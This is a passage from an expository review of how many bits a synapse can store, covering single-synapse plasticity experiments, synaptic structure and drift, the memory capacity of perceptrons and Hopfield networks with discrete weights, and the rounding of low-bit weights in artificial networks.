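O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang (2005), in *Graded bidirectional synaptic plasticity is composed of switch-like unitary events*, extended the approach to depression. They put a fine electrode among the axons in slices of young rat hippocampus. They looked for a spot where a CA1 neuron's response stayed the same when they changed the current by 10%, but vanished abruptly when they lowered it further, which suggests the electrode excites one axon. They then sent one pulse per second, pairing every tenth pulse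 with a large rise in the receiving neuron's voltage to strengthen the synapse, or every third pulse with a small rise to weaken it.

There were 21 potentiations and 12 depressions in 37 experiments. Potentiation raised the average response from 5.9 to 12.1 picoamperes, and depression lowered it from 11.8 to 5.5 picoamperes. The synapses apparently moved between the same two levels in both directions.

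The changes were also fast. O'Connor and colleagues fitted each one with a ramp of adjustable length and compared the results with simulated recordings with ramps of known length. An instantaneous step fitted best, although the 90% confidence interval for the length of the change extended to 51 seconds. Allowing a second step improved the fit no more than it did in control recordings without pairing.

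A synapse's recent history strongly affected which way its strength could change. Depression worked in only one of seven fresh synapses, but in seven of ten that had just been potentiated. Potentiation worked in six of nine fresh synapses, and in all 12 attempts that followed a depression protocol. This makes sense if each synapse has a minimum and a maximum strength and most start at the minimum. On that assumption, 12 of 17 synapses started low.

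In the same experiments, synapses jumped at different times, which explains why plasticity looks gradual in larger recordings. Potentiation took a single pairing at some synapses and 26 at others, while depression took between 16 and 112. When O'Connor and colleagues added up these jumps, they got nearly the same smooth curve that they had recorded from many synapses at once, so a smooth population curve is not evidence that individual synapses change smoothly.

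These recordings are too noisy to rule out small graded changes in strength. The synapses released neurotransmitter on about 54% of pulses. At that rate, the formula for release noise in the previous section gives a standard error of about 9% for an average over 100 responses, and about 13% for the difference between two such averages. A doubling of strength is clear despite this noise, but a 20% change is easy to miss. Small changes could have occurred before or after the jumps, or in the synapses that seemed not to change.

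O'Connor and colleagues tested for intermediate levels. If a synapse starts at an intermediate level, reversing its first jump should carry it past its starting point. Three of eight synapses overshot, compared with the four expected by chance. Eight synapses are too few to rule out a minority with an intermediate level. The pairing was also strong enough to drive synapses to their extremes, so it may have skipped levels that weaker activity would reach.

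The two levels also differed between synapses, and one synapse's high level could be close to another's low level. An image of thousands of such synapses could therefore show a smooth spread of sizes, so the lack of 24 or 26 peaks in the electron microscope data does not rule out switching. For the same reason, the jumps do not support a set of sizes shared by all synapses. They suggest one bit per synapse, measured against that synapse's own two levels, for as long as the recordings lasted, which was an average of ten minutes after a jump and never more than 21.

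### Silent synapses and hidden state

A different kind of discreteness comes from synapses that normally produce no response. Excitatory synapses use two main types of receptor. AMPA receptors carry most of the fast response, while NMDA receptors pass current only when the receiving neuron's voltage is already raised. A silent synapse has working NMDA receptors but no detectable AMPA response, so a spike that reaches it has almost no effect on a resting neuron.

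Montgomery and Madison (2002), in *State-Dependent Heterogeneity in Synaptic Depression between Pyramidal Cell Pairs*, recorded from both neurons at once in more than 175 connected pairs of CA3 cells in cultured slices of hippocampus. About 20% of the pairs the laboratory tested had only silent synapses, 30% had active ones, and the rest had no connection.

Montgomery and Madison argue that silent synapses are not simply the bottom end of a continuous scale, with zero AMPA receptors instead of a few, because recently silent synapses behave differently from others. Ten minutes after potentiation, neither 600 nor 1,200 slow pulses had a significant effect on connections that had been silent. The same stimulation cut potentiated connections that had always been active to less than a quarter of their strength. After half an hour the formerly silent connections could weaken too, but by a different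 chemical route. Blocking NMDA receptors prevented the formerly silent connections from weakening but did not affect the weakening of the others.

Two connections with similar current strength can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same input, which is direct evidence of hidden synaptic state.

Montgomery and Madison also conclude that active synapses change in a graded way, but their argument for this is weaker. They reason that a connection with no silent synapses can still grow stronger, so its active synapses must be adjustable. Two active levels would be enough for that. Each connection also contained perhaps as many as ten synapses, and ten synapses with two levels each can produce 11 different total strengths, which would look graded in a noisy recording.

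The depression data from the CA3 pairs do suggest that two levels separated by a factor of two are too few. If every synapse in a connection dropped from the high to the low level that O'Connor and colleagues measured, the connection would keep about 48% of its strength. But 600 slow pulses left only 21.5%, and 1,200 left 13.8% and completely silenced four of nine connections. Three levels (silent, low and high) could explain these figures, and so could a continuous range. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different connections and one used cultured tissue.

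### Graded change under the microscope

The main evidence against simple switches comes from a method that identifies the synapse visually. *Optical Quantal Analysis* (MacDougall and Fine, 2019) describes the procedure. An experimenter fills a CA1 neuron with a dye that glows when it binds calcium, stimulates nearby axons, and searches the dendrites for a spine that lights up. Neurotransmitter release lets calcium into the spine, so a trial counts as a success if the spine flashes and as a failure if it doesn't. The fraction of successes estimates the probability of release. To estimate the size of the synapse's response, the experimenter subtracts the average voltage change on failed trials from the average on successful ones.

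Enoki, Hu and colleagues (2009) used this method in *Expression of long-term plasticity at individual synapses in hippocampus* and found that single synapses can strengthen and weaken by degrees, mostly through changes on the sending side. Potentiation made release more likely, while the response to each release hardly changed. In three experiments, a voltage response occurred whenever there was a flash, and never without one, which is good evidence that only the imaged synapse was active. In these experiments too, potentiation raised the release probability and had no significant effect on response size.

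The optical method is better at showing which synapse responded than at measuring how strongly. MacDougall and Fine recommend 20 to 25 trials per estimate. With 25 trials and a true release probability of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/25) = 0.1, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.14. A change must therefore be about 0.28, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly. The lowest baseline the laboratory normally accepts is 0.3, which leaves room for only two such increases before the probability reaches its maximum of 1. A synapse with three or four fixed levels would thus be very hard to distinguish from a continuously adjustable one. The result is strong evidence against a rule that every active synapse has exactly two strengths, but much weaker evidence against steps in general.

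The optical and electrical recordings may also have captured different processes. In *Expression of NMDA receptor-dependent LTP in the hippocampus*, Bliss and Collingridge (2013) conclude from the wider literature that potentiation has two mechanisms, one that raises release probability and one that changes the receiving side's response, and that an experiment can trigger either or both. The size of the jumps fits this view. A synapse that releases one vesicle on 54% of spikes can strengthen at most 1.85-fold by becoming more reliable, but O'Connor and colleagues measured an average potentiation of about 2.2-fold. Unless those synapses started with unusually low release probabilities or could release several vesicles at once, their response to each release must have grown as well.

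The experimental conditions also differed. O'Connor and colleagues kept most of their slices at room temperature and held the receiving neuron's voltage fixed except during pairing, while the optical experiments ran near body temperature and let the voltage vary. Nobody yet knows which difference matters most.

### Countable parts

Another argument for discrete strengths is based on the structure of synapses. The postsynaptic density, a layer of protein beneath the receiving neuron's membrane, holds the receptors in place. If this layer consists of standard units, a synapse might grow by adding one unit at a time.

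Super-resolution microscopy, which resolves details too small for ordinary light microscopes, supports the first half of this idea. The imaging work cited in *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* found one to four clusters of receptors, called nanomodules, in each spine. Liu, Hagan and Lisman (2017), in *Gradation (approx. 10 size states) of synaptic strength by quantal addition of structural modules*, tried to reconcile such clusters with the 26 sizes reported by Bartol and colleagues. In their model, a module is a patch of postsynaptic material with or without a cluster of AMPA receptors. Potentiation can fill an empty module or add whole modules, which gives about ten sizes. A synapse with ten equally common sizes would store 3.3 bits, and one with four would store 2 bits.

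The units look less standard at higher resolution. In *The postsynaptic density in excitatory synapses is composed of clustered, heterogeneous nanoblocks*, Sun, Allen and colleagues (2025) built three-dimensional images of rapidly frozen synapses from electron micrographs taken at many angles. They analysed 34 intact synapses from cultured rat neurons and 140 isolated synaptic terminals. In both, the postsynaptic density consisted of blocks with a median width of 30 to 33 nanometres, separated by gaps of 7 or 8 nanometres. The distribution of block areas had several peaks, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that large blocks are small ones joined together.

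It is unclear how these nanoblocks relate to nanomodules. Most are smaller than the clusters seen with light microscopes, though the largest are about the same size. The number of nanoblocks also depends partly on the software, because an algorithm drew the boundaries and Sun and colleagues chose the settings whose output best matched what they saw in the images.

A block doesn't seem to be a unit of strength either. Sun and colleagues could recognize two types of receptor-like particle, and 147 of the 184 blocks in one comparison contained neither. Some of these blocks may hold receptors that the researchers could not classify, and others may be spare scaffolding. Because the researchers made no electrical recordings, we can't tell how much a synapse's strength would change if it gained a block.

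Even if modules set synaptic strength, their contributions would have to be very uniform for the strengths to form visible steps. Suppose each module adds 1 unit of strength on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of the others. Synapses with k modules then have a mean strength of k and a standard deviation of 0.25 × √k. Two equally common groups with bell-shaped distributions of similar width show separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Neighboring groups differ by 1 unit, so 2 × 0.25 × √k must be less than 1, and the peaks merge at around four modules. To keep ten levels apart, the standard deviation of a module's contribution would have to be below about 16% of its mean. Variation in release probability would blur the levels further.

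If synapses are built from uniform modules, the proportional gaps between their sizes should be widest among the smallest synapses, because going from one module to two doubles a synapse's size, while going from nine to ten adds only 11%. The electron microscope studies have found at most two broad peaks in synapse size, with no series of separate peaks at the small end.

*Cooperative stochastic binding and unbinding explain synaptic size dynamics and statistics* (Shomar, Geyrhofer and colleagues, 2017) models a patch of membrane where proteins attach and detach at random, at rates that depend on neighbouring proteins. The model produces clusters of scaffold protein while synapse sizes fluctuate continuously, so finding countable parts in a synapse is poor evidence that its strength is limited to discrete levels.

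### Sizes that keep changing

Synapses keep changing size after plasticity has acted on them. *Principles of long-term dynamics of dendritic spines* (Yasumatsu, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2008) reports daily measurements of the volumes of individual CA1 spines over several days in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. Spines grew, shrank, appeared and vanished. Many kept changing volume even when the researchers blocked synaptic activity, so not all of the changes could reflect experience. These intrinsic fluctuations were typically about 20% of a spine's volume per day, plus a small constant that matters mainly for the smallest spines.

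Spines change in living animals too, not only in the artificial setting of cultured slices. Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011), in *Multiplicative dynamics underlie the emergence of the log-normal distribution of spine sizes in the neocortex in vivo*, tracked hundreds of spines in the auditory cortex of mice for weeks. Larger spines changed more, roughly in proportion to their size. A model with two timescales, one of days and one of months, described the fluctuations well. Repeated proportional changes also tend to produce the lopsided, log-normal distribution of sizes found in the cortex, so this distribution can arise without each size encoding something.

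Some of these changes must be learning, since the mice had normal brain activity. Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes*, tried to separate changes driven by activity history from spontaneous ones by comparing same-axon pairs in living cells. In networks of cultured cortical neurons, they followed synapses that one axon made on the same neuron and compared them with synapses from different axons. If activity history drives the changes, synapses from the same axon should grow and shrink together.

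They did so only modestly. Dvorkin and Ziv attribute about 40% of the change in size to the specific history of activity, 10% to processes that affect the whole cell, and 50% to spontaneous processes in each synapse. If these are shares of the variance and the changes follow a bell curve, one synapse's change in size carries only ½ × log₂(1/0.6) = 0.37 bits about that history. The sizes themselves also matched poorly between synapses on the same axon, as in electron microscope data from mouse cortex.

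The figures from cultured neurons may not apply to the whole brain. Cultured networks lack normal sensory input, and their spontaneous activity may give synapses little lasting information to store. Errors in measuring fluorescent spots can also look like fluctuations. However, measurement error cannot explain all the drift, because drift grows with the time between images and measurement error does not.

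### How drift makes a fine size coarse

A spine with a volume of 0.10 cubic micrometres and a typical daily change of 20% will typically grow or shrink by about 0.02 cubic micrometres by the next day. Neighbouring sizes in the 26-size estimate are 17% apart, so even a spine that started in the middle of its interval would have a 30% chance of being in the same interval a day later. If daily changes are independent, the typical change grows with the square root of time, reaching about 20% × √7 = 53% after a week. About a third of such spines would then be smaller than 0.06 cubic micrometres or larger than 0.17.

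To see how much information survives, suppose that past activity sets a target size for each CA1 spine and that drift begins from there. The pairs measured by Bartol and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 0.86 for the natural logarithm of spine volume across the population, and about 0.17 for the scatter around each spine's target. Drift adds 0.2 per day. Since the population as a whole keeps roughly the same spread, the calculation also needs a weak pull towards the average size. The squared correlation between a spine's target and its size after t days is then

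ρ² = (1 − 0.17²/0.86²) × (1 − 0.2²/0.86²)^t ≈ 0.96 × 0.946^t

and the remaining information is ½ × log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)).

| Time since activity set the size | Information about the target size |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 bits |
| 1 day | 1.7 bits |
| 1 week | 0.8 bits |
| 1 month | 0.15 bits |

The starting figure exceeds the 1.8 bits that two partners share because it includes the error of only one synapse. The later figures are rough because they combine electron microscopy of intact tissue with a drift rate from cultured slices and assume a single timescale. The slow component that Loewenstein and colleagues found in living mice would preserve some information for longer than the table shows.

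Fast drift also conflicts directly with the close match of same-axon pairs in CA1. If two identical spines each drifted independently by 20% a day, their median coefficient of variation would reach 0.083 in about 18 hours. The pairs in adult rats differed by no more than that, though their synapses had presumably existed for much longer. Either spines in the intact hippocampus drift far less than those in cultured slices, or something keeps restoring the match in size between neighbouring partners. Ongoing activity could do this, as could protein exchange along a short stretch of dendrite. In the first case, the table is too pessimistic. In the second, a spine's size records recent activity and continually loses its record of older activity.

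### Which steps could last

A stepped synapse resists drift only if its internal chemistry keeps returning it to the nearest step. Otherwise, even a distinction between two steps fades. The small and large groups of synapses in mouse visual cortex are centred at about 0.04 and 0.17 cubic micrometres. At 20% a day, the typical drift would cover half the distance between the two centres, on a logarithmic scale, in about 13 days.

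O'Connor and colleagues suggest that the enzyme CaMKII may be one source of such stability. It can switch itself into a form that no longer needs calcium, so a large enough calcium signal may drive it to full activity. They also expect slower and possibly more continuous changes to follow the initial jump, but their recordings ended too early to show whether the two levels remained after these changes.

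The evidence for discrete states is currently strongest for silent and active synapses in CA3, because the two respond differently to the same later input. There is good evidence that active CA3-to-CA1 synapses in young rats have two strengths in the first minutes after strong pairing, but the optical results make it unlikely that all such synapses have only two. Claims of about ten levels are based only on structural measurements, and no recording has shown a single synapse stepping through them.

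A decisive test would have to measure the strength of one synapse repeatedly after a jump, for days instead of minutes. This is feasible, since Wiegert and Oertner used light to stimulate and monitor individual synapses for seven days. They found that depression, the weakening of synapses, led to the selective elimination of those that were only weakly integrated. A count of sizes among surviving spines leaves out this lasting loss of connections.

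## Theory of how much coarse weights can store

A network loses surprisingly little memory capacity when every weight is restricted to two values. In the simplest model of a neuron, a two-valued weight can store about 0.83 bits, and a weight with unlimited precision only 2. Physicists calculated these limits in the late 1980s for a fixed set of random patterns that the neuron has to get right all at once. Storing memories that keep arriving is a different problem, because new memories overwrite old ones when weights are discrete, as *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* notes.

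### What one neuron can store

A perceptron is an artificial neuron that outputs 1 if the sum of its N weighted inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. To measure its memory, theorists draw M random input patterns, choose the correct output for each by coin toss, and ask whether any setting of the weights gets all M outputs right. Each coin toss is one bit, so a perceptron that gets them all right has stored M bits, or M/N bits per weight.

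When N is large, a suitable setting almost always exists if M/N is below a critical value, and almost never exists above it. *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) lists the critical values for several kinds of weight. Elizabeth Gardner found a value of 2 for weights of any size and precision, and Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard found 0.83 for weights of +1 or −1.

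Unlimited precision adds little to what a neuron can store, as the case of two weights and a threshold of zero shows. The two weights can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each input pattern defines a line through the origin, and the output is 1 for points on one side and 0 for points on the other. M patterns give M lines, which cut the plane into 2M wedges. All the points in a wedge give the same outputs, so the extra digits that specify where in the wedge the weights lie store nothing. With three patterns, the wedges cover 6 of the 8 possible lists of outputs; with four, 8 of 16; and with ten, only 20 of 1,024. For a neuron with any number of weights N, the share is exactly half when M = 2N, and it drops more steeply around that point as N grows, which is where Gardner's 2 bits per weight comes from.

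Two-valued weights reach their limit after fewer patterns. N of them have 2^N possible settings, and each random pattern rules out about half of those remaining, so after M patterns an average of 2^(N−M) are left. This average falls below one when M exceeds N, so the limit can't be more than 1 bit per weight. The true limit is lower because a few sets of patterns leave many settings and raise the average above what a typical set leaves.

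Krauth and Mézard derived their figure with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) proves that two-valued weights can store this much, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proves that they can't store more, though both proofs assume a specific mathematical condition. So in this problem, about 2.4 two-valued weights store as much as one weight with unlimited precision.

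### Memory networks with clipped weights

Gardner's question came from the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which every neuron connects to every other. A memory is a pattern that sets every neuron to +1 or −1. The network can hold a pattern only if each neuron computes its own correct value from the values of the others. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of perceptron theory, explains that finding the best weights for the whole network therefore reduces to a perceptron problem for a single neuron.

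Hopfield set the weights with a simple rule instead of searching for the best ones. The weight between two neurons is the number of patterns in which they have the same value minus the number in which they differ. Rules like this, which set a connection according to how often two neurons are active together, are called Hebbian. To recall a memory, the network starts from a damaged version of the pattern, and each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of its total input until nothing changes.

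With these weights a large network can recall about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 1,380 patterns in a network of 10,000 neurons. Clipping the weights, which means keeping only their signs, reduces this to about 0.10 patterns per neuron, or 1,000.

The loss is small because the weights are already noisy. When the network recalls one pattern, the others it has stored add random amounts to each neuron's input. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) treats clipping as a second source of noise. Suppose that 10,000 neurons store 1,000 patterns, and that the pattern being recalled contributes 1 unit to a neuron's input. The other patterns contribute noise with a variance of 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. Clipping multiplies the variance, relative to the signal, by π/2, which gives 0.157, so perfect precision would remove only about a third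 of the noise variance. With clipping, the signal falls from 3.2 standard deviations of the noise to 2.5, and the share of neurons that take the wrong value in the first step rises from 0.08% to 0.6%.

*Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) finds that clipping multiplies one measure of capacity by 2/π, a loss of 36%, whereas the drop from 0.138 to 0.10 is only 27%. The equations in Sasaki and Aonishi (2020), *Analysis of the Hopfield model with Discrete Coupling*, explain the difference. As the network settles, feedback amplifies the noise from other patterns but not the noise from rounding, so rounding matters less than in the first step.

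Sasaki and Aonishi also calculated the capacity for finer weights. The table includes two earlier results they cite, for three-valued weights and for unevenly spaced 3-bit weights.

| Weights | Patterns per neuron |
|---|---|
| Sign only | 0.10 |
| −1, 0 or 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 0.1295 |
| 3 bits, best spacing | 0.135 |
| 4 bits, evenly spaced | about 0.135 |
| 8 bits, evenly spaced | about 0.138 |
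| Unlimited precision | 0.138 |

Most of these figures depend on choosing a good range for the weights. If the scheme cuts off every weight beyond one standard deviation, 8 bits give only 0.1287 patterns per neuron, slightly worse than 3 bits with a cut-off at about 2.1 standard deviations.

The learning rule affects capacity much more than precision does. Hopfield's Hebbian rule stores 0.14 patterns per neuron with continuous weights, while the best possible weights store 2. With two-valued weights, the figures are 0.10 and 0.83. Replacing Hopfield's rule with the best possible weights therefore raises capacity 8-fold to 14-fold, while replacing two-valued weights with continuous ones raises it at most 2.4-fold.

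Half the neurons are active in each of these patterns, which is far more than in the brain. Feng and Brunel cite an estimate of about 1% for the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. They found that clipping reduces storage capacity by a factor of about 1.5 at any level of activity. As activity becomes very sparse, the capacity of clipped Hebbian weights approaches the maximum for two-valued weights, but extremely slowly. At 1% activity, it is still only about a third of that maximum.

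All of these networks clip their weights only after learning. Until then, each weight is a precise running count over all the patterns. A synapse with only two strengths can't represent that count, so it would have to be stored somewhere else.

### Good settings that are hard to find

An excitatory synapse can't become inhibitory, so Baldassi and colleagues studied perceptrons whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to L. With only 0 and 1 allowed, and half the inputs active, the capacity is 0.59 bits per weight. With unlimited precision it is 1 bit. In between, it roughly follows the curve

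capacity ≈ 1 − 0.5 / L^0.85

By this formula, 8 levels (3 bits) give about 0.90, 16 give 0.95, and 26 give 0.97. A neuron with 26 levels per synapse, the number of sizes Bartol and colleagues counted in the hippocampus, would therefore store only 7% more than one with 8. Baldassi and colleagues conclude that more than a few bits of precision would benefit a brain or a machine very little.

These capacities show only that suitable weights exist. With unlimited precision, finding them is easy, because the suitable settings form a single region that an algorithm can reach by improving the weights gradually, without getting stuck. With discrete weights the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Early analyses suggested that typical cases were hard too. Almost all the suitable settings have no others nearby, so no series of nearly correct settings leads to them.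 Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts harmful ones less and less often, gets stuck.

The best algorithms Baldassi and colleagues describe nevertheless reach 0.75 bits per weight for weights of ±1, out of a possible 0.83, and a simpler and faster one reaches almost 0.7. They succeed because a small minority of the suitable weight settings lie in dense clusters, and the algorithms end up there. The clusters seem to break up at about 0.76 bits per weight, close to where the best algorithms fail. For weights with more levels, clusters exist up to at least 90% of capacity in every case tested.

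In one test with 501 five-level weights, annealing needed more than a million steps to find a solution. An algorithm that searched for regions with many solutions needed fewer than 10,000, and an improved version needed fewer than 100.

A weight setting inside a cluster is close to many other good settings, so it should still work if some of its weights change. That would suit synapses whose sizes drift. But the fast algorithms don't show that learning can use coarse values alone, because the improved version calculates a graded estimate for each weight and then rounds it.

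### A memory that tolerates rounding but not pruning

*Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (Tamamori, 2026) tested weight rounding in a newer kind of Hopfield network with a much higher capacity. The network stored 300 random patterns in 100 neurons. Each neuron compares the network's current state with every stored pattern, multiplies each similarity by a trained weight, and adds up the results. The weights therefore link patterns to neurons rather than neurons to each other.

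Recall remained perfect when Tamamori rounded each weight to 2 bits, and it was still good at 1 bit. But pruning the smallest 10% of the weights, by setting them to zero, significantly reduced accuracy. Tamamori attributes this to training, which pushes the weights into two groups, one positive and one negative, and spreads the information across all of them. Rounding to 2 bits allows four evenly spaced values from the lowest weight to the highest. These usually don't include zero, so rounding moves small weights away from zero and mostly preserves their signs, which pruning removes.

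The result is weak evidence of how much a coarse weight can store. To compute the similarities, the network has to keep all 300 patterns, which alone take up 30,000 bits, or one bit for each of its 30,000 weights. The rounding test was also easy, because the network started in a stored pattern and only had to preserve it through a single update.

Memory networks can be less sensitive to pruning than to rounding. In the classic Hopfield network, removing a random 10% of the connections reduces the one-step measure of capacity by 10%, while clipping the weights reduces it by 36%.

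### How much Hebbian rules retrieve

Simulations can measure how many bits per weight a network recalls. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026) compared seven Hebbian rules in networks of 2,304 neurons, with 48 active in each pattern. They distorted 10% of each pattern and counted how many patterns a network could store while recalling 90% of them without error.

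| Rule | Weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hebbian | Graded | 0.16 |
| Presynaptic covariance | Graded | 0.16 |
| Hopfield, adapted to sparse activity | Graded | 0.31 |
| Covariance | Graded | 0.31 |
| Willshaw | Two-valued | 0.37 |
| Two Bayesian rules | Graded | 0.52 and 0.54 |

The Willshaw rule switches a synapse from 0 to 1 the first time its two neurons are active together. It outperformed four of the six graded rules, so using graded weights poorly can reduce capacity more than limiting weights to two values. Even with the best rule, the network retrieved barely half a bit per weight, although the simulation stored the weights far more precisely than that. A synapse with 24 distinguishable sizes could likewise contribute much less than 4.6 bits to what an animal can recall.

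These figures are totals divided by the number of weights, and one might learn even less from examining a single weight alone. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that the synapses in a Hebbian network together hold more information than the sum of what they hold separately.

The Willshaw rule failed completely at another task, in which the network saw 20 or more distorted copies of each pattern and had to recall the original, which it had never seen. If two neurons are active together even once by chance, the rule switches their synapse on permanently, so the distortions accumulate along with the pattern. The graded rules record how often two neurons were active together, which averages out the distortions. Lansner and colleagues suggest that this is one reason biological synapses aren't binary. But they also say that an extended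 version of the Willshaw rule would solve the problem, so the cause may be how the rule switches synapses rather than the use of two values.

### Why many small synapses can beat a few precise ones

The comparisons so far have held the number of weights fixed, but a brain also has to fit its synapses into a limited volume, and a strong, reliable synapse takes up more space than a weak, noisy one. *Optimal Information Storage in Noisy Synapses under Resource Constraints* (Varshney, Sjöström and Chklovskii, 2006) argues that maximizing the information stored per unit of volume can explain why typical synapses are noisy, why their strengths vary so widely and why most pairs of neurons have no connection. This is the main argument that coarse synapses are an efficient use of space rather than a defect. The full derivation is in *Optimal Information Storage* (Varshney, 2006).

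The argument compares how information and volume grow with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of a synapse's average response divided by the variance of its response from one spike to the next. If the noise follows a bell curve, a synapse can store at most

½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits

In the simplest version of the model, a synapse's volume is proportional to its signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the volume of an already large synapse then adds only half a bit, while adding a second synapse of the same size doubles the information. But each extra synapse also needs additional volume for its share of axon, dendrite and other cells.

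Suppose a synapse with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 has a volume of 1 unit, and every synapse needs 1 more unit of supporting volume. The table shows how much 256 units of tissue could store with synapses of different average sizes.

| Average synapse volume | Bits per synapse | Synapses in 256 units | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 233 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 128 | 64 |
| 1.7 | 0.72 | 94 | 68 |
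| 3 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 15 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 255 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

A single 4-bit synapse that fills the whole space stores 4 bits, while 64 one-bit synapses in the same space store 64 bits in total. The best average volume is about 1.7 units. Much smaller synapses waste space on support, and much larger ones waste it on precision.

The best synapse size depends on how much supporting volume each synapse needs. With 10 units of supporting volume per synapse, the best synapse has a volume of about 7 units and stores 1.5 bits. A 4-bit synapse would be best only if its supporting volume were about 4.6 times its own volume. If the two volumes are equal, the best synapse stores about 1.1 bits.

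Varshney extends the model to explain the wide range of strengths. In the best mix of sizes, synapses become exponentially rarer as their volume increases, so large ones are rare but never disappear. Many potential connections have zero strength, meaning the synapse is absent.

A cap on synaptic strength can also make discrete strengths optimal, even when any strength within the cap is possible. In one case with a signal-to-noise ratio close to 1, the best distribution has three values: zero with probability one half, and the positive and negative maximum with probability one quarter each. This case doesn't model excitatory synapses, which can't have negative strengths.

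The evidence for the theory is mixed. Varshney analysed recordings from 637 synapses in the cortex of young rats and calculated how much volume a synapse of each strength would have to take up for the observed strengths to be optimal. The calculated volume rose smoothly, roughly with the square root of the average response. This fits the general form of the theory, but existing measurements were not enough to establish how volume actually depends on signal-to-noise ratio.

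A more direct test used the estimate that about 30% of the potential synapses in mouse cortex exist. Given this figure, the theory predicts that synapses take up about 40% more volume than their support, but in reality the support takes up more volume than the synapses. Varshney suggests that the brain may need extra wiring volume to keep signals fast, and the theory doesn't account for signal speed.

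Another reason for caution is that the noise in the model applies only to single responses. A brain that averaged ten responses would cut the variance of this noise tenfold. In the worked example, the best synapses would then be smaller but more precise, with an average volume of about 0.7 units instead of 1.7, and each would store 1.5 bits instead of 0.72. The theory therefore explains why single responses are so unreliable better than it explains why the stored size of a synapse would be coarse. It also assumes ideal encoding and decoding of the stored information, and the Hebbian networks that Lansner and colleagues tested fell far short of that.

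### Information in the choice of connections

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the choice of connections might hold so much more information than their strengths that the strengths become almost negligible. In their model, a potential synapse is a place where two neurons are close enough to connect. The synapse there can be absent, present but silent, or stable and active. Learning stabilizes useful synapses, while useless ones disappear and new ones grow at random places. Over many repetitions, synapses gather at the places needed to store the memories.

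A synapse that can choose among n targets can hold up to log₂ n bits. In a circuit of 80,000 neurons, that is 16.3 bits, far more than 4.7. But this figure is too high for a neuron with many synapses. If a neuron's synapses are interchangeable, only the set of targets matters, and not which synapse goes to which target. A neuron that connects to 10,000 of 80,000 others has a connection fraction p of 0.125, and the information per synapse is

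[p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))] / p = 0.544 / 0.125 ≈ 4.3 bits

Many of those 80,000 neurons are also too far away to connect. If 30% of the potential connections exist, as in the estimate for mouse cortex, the same formula gives 2.9 bits. The choice of connections could therefore store about as much information as their strengths, and it would store much more only if neurons connected to a tiny share of their potential partners.

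These are upper limits, like the logarithm of the number of strengths, and they assume that learning chooses every connection. However, Knoblauch and colleagues show that a network can retrieve structural information. In a small example, they stored memories in a Willshaw network with 49 synapses and then removed the silent ones. The remaining 28 synapses worked exactly as before, so the total information stayed the same and the information per synapse rose by 75%.

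When Feng and Brunel removed all active connections except those with the strongest Hebbian signal, each remaining synapse stored more but the whole network stored less. Removing connections can still be worthwhile if synapses take a lot of resources to maintain. For one assumed value of the resources needed per synapse, the best network had about 10% of its possible connections, similar to the figure for nearby excitatory neurons in cortex, but Feng and Brunel didn't derive that value from measurements.

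Unlike the electron microscope estimates, Varshney's calculation includes structural information, because an absent synapse is one of its possible strengths.

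## Experiments with low-bit weights in artificial networks

The theory in the previous section deals with single neurons and simple memory networks, while the evidence for large practical networks comes from experiments. Language models usually lose little ability when engineers round their weights to about 4 bits after training. Plain rounding to 2 bits ruins them, but further training can restore most of their ability, and some models work well with weights that take only three values.

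### Rounding a block of eight weights

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a trained network, usually in small groups that share a scale, which is the size of one rounding step. The simple 4-bit scheme from the first section sets the scale to the group's largest magnitude divided by 7. For b bits, the divisor is 2^(b−1) − 1. The group below has a largest magnitude of 0.42, so its scale is 0.42/7 = 0.06, and each rounded weight is its code times 0.06.

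| Original weight | Code | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.13 | −2 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.42 | 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| −0.26 | −4 | −0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| −0.38 | −6 | −0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.17 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

If all eight inputs are 1, the original weights add up to 0.26 and the rounded ones to 0.30. The typical (root mean square) weight error is 0.014, about 5% of the typical size of the weights. This percentage grows quickly as the number of bits falls.

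| Bits | Step | Typical error | Error relative to typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0033 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.108 | 42% |

At 2 bits, this scheme allows only −0.42, 0 and 0.42 and leaves the fourth code unused.

Adding inputs does not necessarily reduce the effect of these errors. If the inputs vary independently, the sum of the weighted inputs and the sum of the errors both grow with the square root of the number of inputs, so a 5% error in the weights becomes a 5% error in the neuron's output, whether it has eight inputs or 8,000. Averaging helps only when many weights push the output in the same direction.

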